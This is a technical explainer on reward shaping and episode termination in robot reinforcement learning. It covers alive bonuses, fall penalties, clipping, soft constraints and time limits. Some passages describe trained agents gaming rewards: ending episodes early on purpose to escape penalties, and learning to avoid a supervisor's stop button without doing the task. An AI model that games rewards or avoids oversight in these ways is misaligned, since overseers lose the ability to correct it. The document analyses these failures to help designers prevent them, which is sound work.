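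With the same driving model, the adjustable offset reduced the share of vehicles that collided from 1.09 to 0.67 percent on one set of traffic recordings and from 1.38 to 0.70 percent on another. These are averages over seven training runs, and the results varied enough between runs to make the first difference less certain than the second. Both versions add a positive constant, so the comparison tests the strength of the incentive to survive rather than its sign.

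Konstantinidis and colleagues also tried average rewards from 1 to 39. Higher values made the driving safer, with most of the gain at the low end. They also made the simulated vehicles follow the recorded ones more closely at first, but less closely beyond a certain level. These results suggest that a constant offset can change which behaviour is best, although the researchers describe it as leaving the best behaviour, as judged by the discriminator, unchanged. The arithmetic for tasks that can end also suggests that it matters, since at their γ of 0.95, adding 5 to every step is equivalent to a penalty of 100 for ending the episode.

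In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly through simulated forests at about 7 metres per second. Episodes ended at the goal or in a collision. The imitation method they started from gives the absorbing state a reward of +2 in the expert's episodes and −2 in the learner's. In their early experiments, the drone received high rewards for reaching terminal states even when it was dangerously close to obstacles.

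They lowered the +2 to 0 and kept the −2. They also calculated the value of an ending directly, as the reward divided by 1 − γ, instead of learning it by bootstrapping. In the densest forest, with the goal 60 metres away, the average distance flown over 30 flights rose from 19 to 40 metres. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Kostrikov and colleagues had found the direct calculation much less stable than bootstrapping, whereas Kim and colleagues found it more stable, so neither method is consistently the more stable one.

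## Making survival worth more than falling in locomotion training

Reward functions for walking robots contain many small per-step penalties that can add up to a time penalty, though designers seldom write one explicitly. Margolis and Agrawal (2022) observe in *Walk These Ways* that gaits learned only from a reward for following speed commands have not been shown to work on real robots, so designers also penalize high torques, jerky commands, slipping feet and a tilting body. These penalties are highest for a robot that cannot yet walk, which also earns the least for following commands. Margolis and Agrawal warn that such a robot may learn to abandon its task or end the episode early.

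### Why a beginner gains by falling

In *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022) trained Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, with a reward of up to 3 per step for matching the commanded velocity and up to 3 for matching the commanded turning rate. Both rewards shrink exponentially as the squared error grows.

Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, and an unskilled robot shakes on the spot instead. It receives 3 × e^(−1) = 1.10 for velocity and the full 3 for not turning, or 4.10 in total. Its penalties might look like this:

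| What the robot does | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Its body tilts by 0.5 radians (29 degrees) | 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 |
| Its body moves vertically at 0.5 m/s and rolls and pitches at 2 rad/s | 1.5 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 1.50 |
| The targets for its 12 joints jump back and forth by 0.2 radians | 1.20 + 2.30 = 3.50 |
| Its 12 motors each apply 10 newton-metres | 0.0006 × 12 × 10² = 0.72 |

The penalties total 6.47, so if the reward were a plain sum, it would be −2.37 for this step. Continuing like this forever would give a discounted return of −237 at γ = 0.99. Ji and colleagues apply a penalty of 10 when the robot's body hits the ground, which is less than the robot would lose in five more such steps, or a twentieth of a second. They avoid this problem by combining the terms differently, as described below.

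As in the wolf example, ending the episode early benefits only an agent that hasn't yet learned the task. A robot that tracks both commands perfectly and incurs penalties of 1.5 earns 4.5 per step, even when rewards and penalties are simply added.

Other reward functions have similar margins. The reward in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) is the sum of nine terms, none of which penalises falling. A vertical body speed slightly over 0.6 metres per second is enough to cancel the whole reward for perfect velocity tracking.

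The more ways an episode can end, the easier it is for the robot to escape its penalties. In *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) trained the controller of Atalante, a leg exoskeleton for people with disabilities, to keep its balance after a push. For the user's safety, they ended an episode under several conditions, including when the pelvis dropped too low, the feet came too close together or the motors drew more than 3 kilowatts. Such endings make the agent careful if its rewards are always positive, but Duburcq and colleagues warn that it otherwise "tends to kill itself on purpose".

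### The alive bonus

The simplest remedy is an alive bonus, b:

r = task reward − penalties + b

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), an early example, adds a constant to the reward at each step to keep the policy from ending its episodes early. The constant is 0.2 for the simulated biped and 0.05 for the quadruped. The rest of the biped's reward is its forward speed minus small penalties for control effort and foot impacts.

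When the biped stands still with penalties of 0.15, the 0.20 bonus raises its reward from −0.15 to +0.05. With penalties of 0.30, the reward is still −0.10, and falling can still give a higher total. The bonus therefore has to exceed the net penalty on a typical step early in training, which may be much larger than it is for a trained robot. For the shaking Mini Cheetah, the bonus would have to exceed 2.37. *HuMBLE* describes its survival reward as an offset that keeps the total reward positive.

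As a side effect, the robot also collects the bonus even when it does nothing. The bonus doesn't change the difference in reward between a step spent walking and a step spent standing, but it increases the reward lost in a fall, and a robot that walks falls more often than one that stands.

A reward function can create this problem without a term called an alive bonus. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 90-centimetre humanoid to cross stepping stones and narrow beams. A policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of these obstacles to avoid falling, and with only the usual reward for tracking velocity, the robot never crossed. The reward weights explain why. A robot that stands upright and faces the right way earns 3.1 per step, made up of 2.0 for its turning rate and 1.1 for its posture. Tracking the commanded velocity perfectly adds only 2.0 more.

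Suppose that γ is 0.99, penalties are negligible and a robot standing still earns no velocity reward. Standing still is then worth 3.1/0.01 = 310. If the robot has a probability h of falling at each step while walking, walking is worth 5.1/(0.01 + 0.99h), which is more than 310 only if h is below about 0.0065. At 50 steps per second, standing still is therefore worth more than walking if the robot falls more than about once every three seconds of walking.

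Chen and colleagues added a reward of 1.5 whenever the forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. The robot can slow down for an obstacle and still get this reward, but it gets none of it if it stops. By the same calculation, walking is now better as long as the robot falls less than once every 1.8 seconds. A more common remedy is to reward progress toward a goal position, but their robot could not measure its position.

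Discounting can also encourage a robot to wait. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot receives its main reward at the end of the episode for being at a target. Until then it receives penalties, which are larger when it walks. Arriving early doesn't bring the reward any sooner, so the robot gains by putting off the walk. At γ = 0.99, postponing a penalty of 5 by 200 steps reduces its discounted size to 0.67. A designer could add a small penalty for standing still far from the target, but this is another per-step penalty that a robot could escape by falling.

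### Keeping every reward above zero

Instead of adding a bonus and hoping it is large enough, a designer can replace costs with positive exponentials, as in the pendulum experiment. Duburcq and colleagues convert each cost c, such as the distance between the feet and their proper positions, into

K(c) = exp(−κc²)

which is 1 when the cost is zero and approaches 0 as the cost grows. The total reward is a weighted sum of these terms. The constant κ sets how quickly each reward fades. With κ = 4, an error of 0.5 earns 0.37, an error of 1 earns 0.018 and an error of 2 earns about 0.0000001. An ordinary squared penalty for the same errors would be −0.25, −1 and −4.

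With these numbers, the side effect is that a robot gains almost no reward for reducing its error from 2 to 1.5, although the squared penalty would have improved by 1.75. Duburcq and colleagues note that the gradient vanishes for very large and very small errors, so κ has to suit the range of errors that matters. They also use separate terms for features such as foot position and pelvis motion, because if many joint errors shared a single exponential, one large error would remove the reward for improving any of the others.

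They also tested these terms' contribution by replacing the entire reward with +1 per step. Training progressed about equally well for the first 25 million steps, then slowed, and the final policy was slightly worse. A plain alive bonus, together with strict rules about what ends an episode, was enough for most of the learning. But the task was to stay standing after a push, where survival is nearly the whole objective, and the same reward would give a robot no reason to walk.

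Bounded positive rewards matter even more when a safety violation only makes termination more likely. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the reward at each step by 1 − δ, where δ is a termination probability that rises with the violation. Suppose a step has a task reward of 1 and a power penalty of 3. The robot gets −2 with no violation, −1 with δ = 0.5, and almost 0 with δ close to 1, so a worse violation increases the reward. The paper avoids this by making every term non-negative and rewarding low power use instead of penalizing high power use, so that a violation can only reduce the return.

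**Clipping** leaves the penalties as they are and replaces a negative total with zero:

r = max(0, task reward − penalties)

In LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework that keeps the package name of Rudin and colleagues' legged_gym, the only_positive_rewards setting clips negative reward totals to zero. According to the framework's *legged_robot_config.py* documentation, clipping is on by default and the termination penalty is zero. According to its *legged_robot.py* documentation, the code adds up the reward terms, clips the total, and then adds any termination penalty. Clipping last would erase the penalty for a fall on any step whose total was negative.

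Clipping negative total rewards to zero removes the incentive to fall, but it doesn't always give the robot a reason to stay up. If an untrained robot's total is negative at every step and there is no termination penalty, standing, shaking and falling all earn zero until the robot happens on a behavior that earns a positive reward.

Clipping negative step rewards to zero hides the difference between bad and worse behaviour. Steps with totals of −1 and −50 both give a reward of zero, so the robot isn't rewarded for improving from one to the other. Clipping can also favour one violent movement over two moderate ones, because the robot can earn more by concentrating its penalties in one step. If each step has a task reward of 1, two steps with penalties of 0.6 give 0.4 each, or 0.8 in total. If the robot instead takes the entire penalty of 1.2 on the first step, it receives 0 for that step and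 1 for the next, or 1 in total.

**Multiplying** the task reward by an exponential of the penalties avoids this hard cut-off. Ji and colleagues use

r = task reward × exp(−0.2 × penalties)

and say that it discourages early termination by keeping the reward positive. Margolis and Agrawal use the same form with 0.02 in place of 0.2. For the shaking Mini Cheetah, the result is 4.10 × exp(−1.29) = 1.12, compared with −2.37 for the plain sum. The table compares the formulas on this robot and three others with the same command, leaving out a small reward for the timing of its steps.

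| Behaviour | Plain sum | Sum plus a bonus of 3 | Sum clipped at zero | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks well (task 6, penalties 1.5) | 4.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Stands still (task 4.10, penalties 0) | 4.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Shakes in place (task 4.10, penalties 6.47) | −2.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Shakes with double the penalties | −8.8 | −5.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

Only multiplication keeps every reward positive and still ranks all four behaviours correctly. But it also scales the effect of the penalties with the task reward. A robot with a task reward of 0.05 can lose at most 0.05 however violently it moves, so it has little reason to move smoothly until it starts to succeed at the task. The total stays positive only if the task reward does. In Ji and colleagues' version, the reward for step timing can fall slightly below zero when the robot should be standing but has its feet in the air.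 If this term ever made the whole task reward negative, larger penalties would increase the total.

None of the formulas does much to discourage standing still, which earns about nine-tenths as much as walking well in every column. Under the multiplied reward, standing still earns more than walking once the penalties of walking exceed 1.9. Ji and colleagues' robot still learned to run at 3.75 metres per second. They raised the commanded speed during training, and a robot that stands still when commanded to run at 3.5 metres per second earns almost no velocity reward.

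Duburcq and colleagues moved the smoothness penalty out of the reward and into the loss function, which the training algorithm minimizes when it adjusts the network. The penalty measures how much the policy's output changes between successive steps and between similar states. The agent's return doesn't include this penalty, so the agent can't raise its return by falling early to avoid it. This works for smoothness because the algorithm can calculate it directly from the network. A penalty for hitting the ground too hard depends on the simulated physics, so it is harder to move out of the reward.

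### Fixed penalties for a fall

Many projects keep the plain sum of reward terms and add a one-off penalty when the robot falls. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *MPC-Injection* (2026), which trains a quadruped, both give termination a weight of −10. *RuN* (2025) uses −200 for the Unitree G1 humanoid, along with an alive bonus of 1.0. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reprints the code for the older humanoid task in the Isaac Gym simulator, which also has both an alive reward and a "death cost".

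These weights are easy to misread because the termination penalty applies once and the others apply at every step. In the miniature humanoid's reward function, a body tilt of 0.5 radians has a penalty of about 2.4 per step, so the robot loses as much in just over four steps as it would from the −10 for falling. In *MPC-Injection*, the same tilt has a penalty of about 0.66 per step, so it takes about 15 steps to match the same −10. In *RuN*, the penalty is about 0.46 per step, which is smaller than the alive bonus. Some frameworks multiply every weight by the length of a time step, but the comparison stays the same as long as they scale the termination weight too.

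By the break-even formula for a robot that can fall at once, a penalty of 10 is enough at γ = 0.99 only if the net loss from continuing averages less than 0.1 per step. A penalty of 200 is enough for an average loss of up to 2 per step. The shaking Mini Cheetah, which loses 2.37 per step, would need a penalty of more than 237.

A larger penalty for falling also makes a robot more timid, which is a reason not to choose a huge number. In the calculation for Chen and colleagues' humanoid, with the extra reward for moving forward, walking was better than standing as long as the robot averaged more than 1.8 seconds between falls. Adding a penalty of 200 per fall would raise that threshold to about 2.9 seconds. A robot early in training that can't yet walk that long without falling gets a better return by standing still.

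### Tying the penalty to the critic's estimate

A fixed penalty for falling doesn't stay the right size throughout training, because the value of continuing changes as the robot improves and as the designer adds other penalties or harder terrain. In *AGILE*, an open-source workflow for training humanoid robots, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) propose a method that adjusts to these changes.

They start from the condition that a fixed penalty must satisfy to discourage falling. Let x_T be the last state of an episode, V(x_T) the critic's estimate of the return from continuing there, and p the negative reward for falling. Then p must be less than V(x_T) in every state where an episode can end.

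Their value-bootstrapped termination replaces the fixed number with the critic's own estimate and an offset σ. The reward on the last step becomes

r_T + γV(x_T) − σ after a bad ending, such as a fall

r_T + γV(x_T) + σ after a good ending, such as reaching a goal

r_T + γV(x_T) after a neutral ending, such as a timeout

The term γV(x_T) makes the ending worth as much as if the episode had continued, and the offset then makes it worse or better. Zhao and colleagues use σ = 5 for every task. They can do this because they apply the offset after rescaling the rewards to try to keep the standard deviation of the returns near 1.

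The next table shows the value of a fall at γ = 0.99 under three rules. It omits r_T, which is the same in every column.

| V(x_T) | Continuing | Fall, no penalty | Fall, fixed penalty of 10 | Fall, *AGILE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −19.8 | 0 | −10 | −24.8 |
| +20 | 19.8 | 0 | −10 | 14.8 |

*AGILE*'s rule is the only one that makes falling worse than continuing when continuing is worth −20. When continuing is worth +20, it penalizes falling the least, because the robot loses only 5 by falling, compared with 19.8 or more under the other rules. If this were its only effect, the method would give a robot that walks well less reason to avoid falling than an ordinary termination does.

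But the offset grows, because the critic learns from these same rewards. Consider a state from which the robot always falls on the next step. Its value is the reward on the last step, which under the new rule includes the state's own value:

V = r_T + 0.99V − 5

Subtracting 0.99V from both sides gives 0.01V = r_T − 5, so V = 100r_T − 500. Without the offset, V would be 100r_T, so the offset of 5 lowers the value by 5/(1 − γ) = 500, the figure Zhao and colleagues report. It is as if the robot stayed in its last state forever and received 5 less reward at every step. To train their robots to stand up, they used γ = 0.995, for which the same calculation gives 1,000.

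The offset lowers the value estimate gradually. If each update moves the estimate all the way to its target, the total reduction is 5 after one update, 9.95 after two and 14.85 after three. It takes 69 updates to reach 250, half of the full 500.

The full shift of 500 also applies only where a fall is certain. Suppose the robot falls from some state with probability q and otherwise moves to a safe state whose value the offset doesn't affect. The same algebra gives a shift of 5q/(1 − 0.99q), which is about 5 if the robot falls half the time, 41 if it falls nine times in ten, and 249 if it falls 99 times in 100. The method therefore penalizes states where a fall is nearly certain much more than states where it is only likely, so a robot that can often recover from a stumble has less reason to avoid every stumble.

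Zhao and colleagues compared their method with a hand-tuned termination penalty on a task where the Booster T1, a humanoid robot, had to get up from a random fallen position. They trained each version with five random seeds. With the new method, a higher share of episodes lasted until the time limit instead of ending early, and the results varied much less between seeds. The same σ also worked on their other tasks without tuning.

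This is good evidence that the method prevents bad endings on this task, and the low variation matters to anyone who can do only a few training runs. It is weaker evidence about how well the robot stands up, because a robot that lay still until time ran out could also score well on this measure. Zhao and colleagues did transfer the stand-up policies to real T1 and G1 robots, so their robots did more than survive. They reported the comparison with a tuned penalty for only one task on one robot.

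### When the critic is still wrong

An ordinary termination gives the critic one value that is certainly correct, the zero after a fall. *AGILE* bootstraps from the last state instead, so it loses this known value. If the critic's estimate of V(x_T) is 50 too high, an ordinary termination corrects the error immediately, but *AGILE*'s target is itself 49.5 too high.

An overestimate of this size can outweigh the offset. Suppose the true value of continuing is −20 and the critic estimates the last state's value at +30. A fall then appears to be worth 0.99 × 30 − 5 = 24.7. If the critic correctly estimates the values of the states the robot could reach by staying up, falling looks better than staying up, and the policy may shift toward falling until the critic improves.

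Zhao and colleagues note that the modified update is a contraction with factor γ. If the critic stored a separate number for each state and updated all of them fully, its largest error would shrink toward zero by at least 1 percent per update at γ = 0.99, though an error of 50 could take 69 updates to halve. They prove no general guarantee for neural networks, and this one does not apply because changing a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others.

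A different problem arises if the critic's estimates start near zero, because V(x_T) then contributes almost nothing and the rule is little more than a fixed penalty of 5. The rule protects against early falls only as the critic learns how bad it is to continue. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate estimates can feed back into training. If the critic's error rises after a designer switches the method on, they advise reducing σ or fixing the underlying rewards first.

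They also offer a way to help the beginner directly. Their "virtual harness" applies simulated forces to the robot's body that push it toward an upright posture and the right height, like a spring with a damper:

upward force = K_p × (desired height − height) − K_d × vertical speed

A similar formula gives the torque that corrects a tilt. The harness weakens as training proceeds, so the final policy must balance without it. On a task where the G1 walks at different commanded heights, again with five seeds, runs with a harness that faded over the first 2,000 iterations got through the initial period of negative rewards faster, reached a higher final reward, and varied less. The harness doesn't change the reward for falling, but it keeps the robot upright long enough to learn that walking yields more reward.

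## Choosing which failures end an episode

A robot in training falls thousands of times, and designers usually have the training program reset it after each fall rather than leave it struggling on the ground. Some also end the episode sooner, when the body tilts past a limit or a motor exceeds its rated torque. Ending early saves simulation time on hopeless states. It also removes any reward the agent would have earned afterward, which acts as a penalty the designer never wrote.

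### What a fall costs when it ends the episode

In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to copy recorded human movements such as walks, kicks and backflips. An episode ended when the torso or head touched the ground, and the character received zero reward for the remaining time. A fallen character seldom gets back to the movement it is meant to copy, so if episodes continued after a fall, most of the early data would show characters struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity to model those states.

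Ending the episode at a fall also mattered because it removed all the reward the character could earn lying down. At each step, the character received between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to the recording, and it could earn part of this on the ground by moving its limbs in time with the recording. If it earned 0.36 per step that way, lying down forever would be worth 36 at γ = 0.99, which may be more than it could get by attempting a backflip early in training.

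Peng and colleagues tested the rule by training some characters without it, in episodes that always lasted 20 seconds. The table gives the final scores as a share of the highest possible return.

| Movement | Episode ends on a fall | Episode always lasts 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

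The rule more than doubled the scores for the three acrobatic movements and made almost no difference to walking. Most of the scores come from a single training run, though the researchers saw consistent behaviour when they repeated runs. They switched the rule off for the final test, so the low scores don't come only from cutting episodes short. The experiment can't separate the effect of better data from that of the lost reward, because removing the rule removes both.

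The implicit penalty needs no tuning, and it grows as the agent improves. At γ = 0.99, a character that earns 0.3 per step loses about 30 by ending its episode, and one that earns 0.8 loses about 80. This works only because every term in the reward is positive. Suppose a robot's penalties outweigh its rewards, so that it averages −0.2 per step on its feet and −0.5 on the ground. Staying up forever is worth −20 and lying down forever is worth −50, so the robot loses 30 by falling if the episode continues but gains 20 if the fall ends it. Ending episodes at a fall, which kept the acrobats on their feet, would teach this robot to fall unless the designer first made the rewards positive with an alive bonus or by clipping.

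### Softening the cut-off

Ending the episode at every broken limit becomes impractical when there are many limits. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, under more than 60 limits, including limits on the torque, speed and acceleration of each of its 12 joints. An untrained robot breaks at least one of these at almost every step. If any violation stopped all future reward, the robot would earn nothing whatever it did, and the algorithm could not distinguish a slightly bad movement from a terrible one.

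Their method, Constraints as Terminations, replaces the hard cut-off with a probability δ that future reward stops:

δ = the largest value, over all constraints i, of p_i × min(c_i / m_i, 1)

Here c_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it stays within the limit. The scale m_i is a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit, and p_i is a cap chosen by the designer. The algorithm doesn't draw a random number to decide whether to stop. It multiplies the reward and the value of the next state by 1 − δ, so the target for the critic becomes

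(1 − δ) × (r + γV(s′))

Solo-12's torque limit is 3 newton-metres. Suppose a motor applies 3.6, exceeding the limit by 0.6, which is half the largest recent excess of 1.2. If the termination probability δ is capped at 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. With a step reward of 1, a next-state value of 80 and γ = 0.99, the violation lowers the target from 80.2 to 70.2. An excess half as large would lower it by about 5 instead of 10, so the robot has a reason to reduce a violation even before it can avoid one.

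A violation cuts only the reward, so the simulated robot keeps moving. The algorithm collects data from beyond the limits and can learn how to get back inside them. But some simulation time goes to states that a reset would have avoided.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set the cap on δ at 1 for a few hard constraints: collisions of the body or knees, and excessive force on a foot. They raised the cap from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other constraints. Setting every cap to 1 made learning fail completely, even though δ still depended on the size of the violation. This is probably because there are 60 limits, and an untrained robot is nearly always close to its worst recent violation of at least one. If δ is 0.8 at each step, only 0.03 percent of the reward remains after five steps. With a cap of 0.05, the same violations give δ = 0.04, and 82 percent remains.

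Over four training runs in simulation, the version with soft caps earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. N-P3O, a more complicated algorithm for constrained learning, earned 593 and exceeded a limit 8 percent of the time. Both versions with hard cut-offs, one with every cap at 1 and one that stopped all reward at any violation, earned zero.

The researchers then ran the soft version on a real Solo-12, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles: a slope, a platform about as high as the robot's body, stairs climbed forward, and stairs climbed sideways. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot so it could receive the heights of the ground around it. The table gives percentages.

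| Training | Success on sideways stairs | Success on platform | Success on all four | Time over a torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following speed commands is a reward | 42.5 | 77.5 | 79.4 | 0.5 |
| Following speed commands is a constraint | 85.0 | 85.0 | 90.6 | 1.7 |
| Style limits apply on all terrain | 40.0 | 17.5 | 34.4 | 3.7 |

The robot in the first row often didn't try to climb the stairs sideways. This resembles the idle policy described earlier, since a robot that doesn't try can't exceed many limits. For the robot in the second row, failing to follow the command counted as a violation, so not trying also reduced its reward. That robot succeeded more often but exceeded its torque limits for more than three times as long.

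In the third row, a limit rules out the task. The style limits, which include keeping the body within 0.1 radians (6 degrees) of level, were meant for flat ground, but this version applied them everywhere. A robot has to tilt to climb a platform, so the limits penalized the movement it needed. The other two versions applied them only on flat terrain.

### When a violation makes the reward better

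Multiplying a reward by 1 − δ lowers it only if the reward is positive. In the earlier example of a robot with a task reward of 1 and a power penalty of 3, a violation with δ = 0.5 raised the step's reward from −2 to −1.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* explains why this flaw is likely to matter in practice. A motor's power is its torque times its speed, and the constraints limit both, so the robot tends to break those limits just when its power penalty is largest. When it breaks a hard constraint, δ is 1 and the penalty disappears, so the robot is penalized no more for using a huge amount of power than for using none.

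The violation also scales down the value of everything that follows, so whether the robot gains from it depends on the value of the next state. If that value is 50, the target at γ = 0.99 falls from 47.5 to 23.75, and the robot still loses by breaking the limit. If it is −50, the target rises from −51.5 to −25.75, and the robot gains. As with early crashes, an agent early in training with a negative expected return is most at risk.

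The paper's remedy is to make every reward term non-negative, so that multiplying by 1 − δ can never increase the total. But the multiplication still reduces the power term's weight during a violation. If low power earns 1 and high power earns 0.1, a δ of 0.5 shrinks the difference from 0.9 to 0.45.

Chane-Sane and colleagues had already assumed non-negative rewards, and noted that this excludes no reward function with a lower bound. A designer can add a constant to such a function to make its rewards non-negative. But the constant changes the objective. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proves that when violations scale down future reward in this way, adding a constant to every reward adds a term to the objective that is proportional to the probability of survival.

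For example, suppose a careful robot earns 0.5 per step and never breaks a limit, while a reckless one earns 1.2 but has δ = 0.01 at every step. At γ = 0.99, the careful robot's return is 50 and the reckless one's is 59.7. Adding 1 to every reward raises these to 150 and 109.4, so the careful robot now has the higher return. Shifting rewards above zero also changes how much survival is worth, so designers should calculate the effect.

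The case for non-negative terms rests on this algebra. The lunar paper's experiments varied the constraints but kept the form of the reward fixed, so they don't measure how much harm the penalties would have done. They do show that the constraints work in simulation. In tests on a four-legged robot with an arm, knee torque exceeded its limit 0.006 percent of the time with the full set of constraints and 13.92 percent of the time without the soft ones. There were no hard violations in 5,000 test episodes. The simulation continues after a violation, so early endings cannot have hidden any.

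Violating a soft constraint still only reduces the agent's reward, and for the lunar robot, exceeding the speed limit was sometimes worth that loss. It exceeded the limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.58 percent of the time. Its targets were up to 2.5 metres away and its episodes lasted 10 seconds, so without speeding it could reach the farthest targets only by moving at the limit for the whole episode.

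The scale m_i can also make a constraint too weak. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling object, grip it and stop its rotation. A single constraint can cover phases with violations of very different sizes. If the largest excess is 1 during the approach and 0.02 during the grip, a cap of 0.25 gives δ = 0.005 for the worst error in the grip, where precision matters most. The researchers split each such constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only near contact, each with its own scale. When they used a single limit instead, training failed as they had predicted.

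### When a supervisor stops the agent

An episode can also end because someone presses a stop button. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, mentioned earlier for its finding about zero-reward stops, simulated this in Lunar Lander, a game in which a small spacecraft has to land gently. A well-trained policy acted as the supervisor instead of a person. The researchers started with a policy that imitated demonstrations and normally fine-tuned it with a reward of −1 for each stop, while keeping it close to the original.

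The reward for a stop was set to zero, so training should have left the policy unchanged. The policy collapsed because the researchers had marked stops as terminations, and the zero value after each stop acted as a penalty.

Suppose the lander's next state has a value of 50, γ is 0.99, and a stop has the usual reward of −1. If the stop is a termination, the target is −1. If it is a truncation, the algorithm still adds the next state's discounted value, 49.5, and the target is 48.5. The researchers adopted truncation, which penalizes the stop by 1, as intended. Termination would penalize it by 50.5.

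Even with the right target, a policy can learn to avoid stops without learning to do the task. When the supervisor stopped only landers that descended too fast near the ground, policies trained solely to avoid stops stayed away from the ground. Policies that also had to stay close to the original policy learned to land.

Truncation doesn't recover the data lost after a stop, either. Missed and false stops both weaken the signal, but a false stop also hides the rest of the episode. When the researchers added false stops until 99 percent of otherwise successful episodes would have contained one, their method's success rate fell from 99 to 61 percent. It fell only to 95 percent when the supervisor instead missed 99 percent of the moments that called for a stop.

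In other tasks, a stop really does end the agent's chance to earn reward. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a passenger who puts up with some bad driving and eventually stops the car. Their Termination Markov Decision Process gives each action a hidden cost. At each step, the probability of a stop is

1 / (1 + exp(b − C))

where C is the total cost so far and b is the passenger's patience. With b = 5, the probability is 0.7 percent when C is 0, 12 percent when C is 3, and 50 percent when C is 5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are zero after a stop, so the car always has a reason to keep its passenger content. With a large enough time penalty, it could gain by driving badly until the passenger gave up.

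The agent has to learn the hidden costs from the stops alone. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained networks to estimate these costs, gave the agent the estimated total, and discounted future reward by the estimated chance of avoiding a stop. They tested this in a driving game, with a model of human stops built from 512 examples labelled by five people. Over five training runs, their method averaged a reward of 8.3, compared with 7.4 for a standard method with a fixed penalty for each stop and 4.9 for one without a penalty. The runs varied enough that the gap between 8.3 and 7.4 is uncertain. Without the adjusted discount, their method scored 5.9.

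The lander and the car need opposite treatment because the lander's supervisor is a training aid, while the car's passenger will still be there after training. The researchers tested the lander's final policies without the supervisor.

### A rule for each kind of ending

The choice depends on whether the event would end the real task, and whether the agent could recover from it.

| Event | What to do | What to check |
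|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the goal | Terminate | The finish reward makes finishing better than every other ending |
| A fall or crash from which the agent can't recover | Terminate | Continuing is worth more than failing, even for a beginner |
| A stop by a passenger or safety system that will remain in use | Terminate | The agent can observe, or estimate, what makes a stop likely |
| A stop by a supervisor who is present only in training | Truncate, with a separate penalty if the stop marks a mistake | The reward also favours doing the task |
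| The agent reaches the edge of the simulated area, but the real task would go on | Truncate | The critic has some data from similar states |
| A stumble, a light scrape or a brief excess of torque | Let the episode run on, with a penalty or a soft constraint | With a soft constraint, rewards are never negative |

The same event can belong in different rows for different machines. Hitting a wall ends the run for a drone that breaks, but if a small racing car can reverse and drive on, a collision should incur a penalty without ending the episode.

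A tilt limit is harder to set because it predicts a fall instead of detecting one. If the robot nearly always falls after passing 60 degrees, ending the episode there saves data and does little harm. If it often recovers, the limit will teach it to avoid movements that would have worked. A designer can check by turning the limit off, running the best available policy on the hardest terrain, and counting how many successful runs exceeded the limit.

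Truncating every episode at the same boundary prevents the agent from collecting data beyond it, so the critic has to extrapolate the values of states there. Estimates that are too high will draw the agent toward the boundary. Letting a small share of episodes continue past it would give the critic real returns to learn from.

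## Deciding whether the time limit is part of the task

A time limit of T steps is a termination if the real task ends then, and a truncation if it only resets the simulator to give the agent more varied experience. The designer has to decide which it is before training, because this determines what the agent should observe and what the critic should learn from the last step.

Asking what would happen to the real machine at time T helps to decide whether a time limit belongs to the task. A robot that has to catch a ball fails if it arrives after the ball has landed, so its deadline is part of the task. A drone whose simulator resets every 20 seconds would keep flying in the real world. The table follows the targets that Pardo and colleagues give. In it, k is the number of steps left, counted before the agent acts.

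| | The task ends at T | The limit only resets the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Its state and the remaining time | Its state alone |
| Target on an ordinary step | r + γV(s′, k − 1) | r + γV(s′) |
| Target on the step that reaches the limit | r | r + γV(s′) |

An agent that receives the remaining time as part of its observation is called time-aware. If the time limit T is fixed, the elapsed time works just as well. The Farama Foundation provides a Gym wrapper that adds the current step number to the observation. On a physical robot, a clock can replace the step count.

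### Why the agent needs to see a real deadline

Suppose a car on a circuit earns 1 for every step it stays on the track, and the task ends after 1,000 steps. Without discounting, passing a certain corner is worth 1,000 at the start and 10 when ten steps remain. The car's position and speed may be identical both times, so a critic whose input doesn't include the time must give both moments the same value. It learns an average that is too low early in the episode and too high near the end.

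With discounting, the confusion is serious only toward the end of the episode. At γ = 0.99, the corner is worth almost 100 at the start and still 95 with 300 steps left. Pardo and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulated inverted pendulum, where a time-aware critic learned how the value declines as time runs out, while a critic without time information slowly learned a constant.

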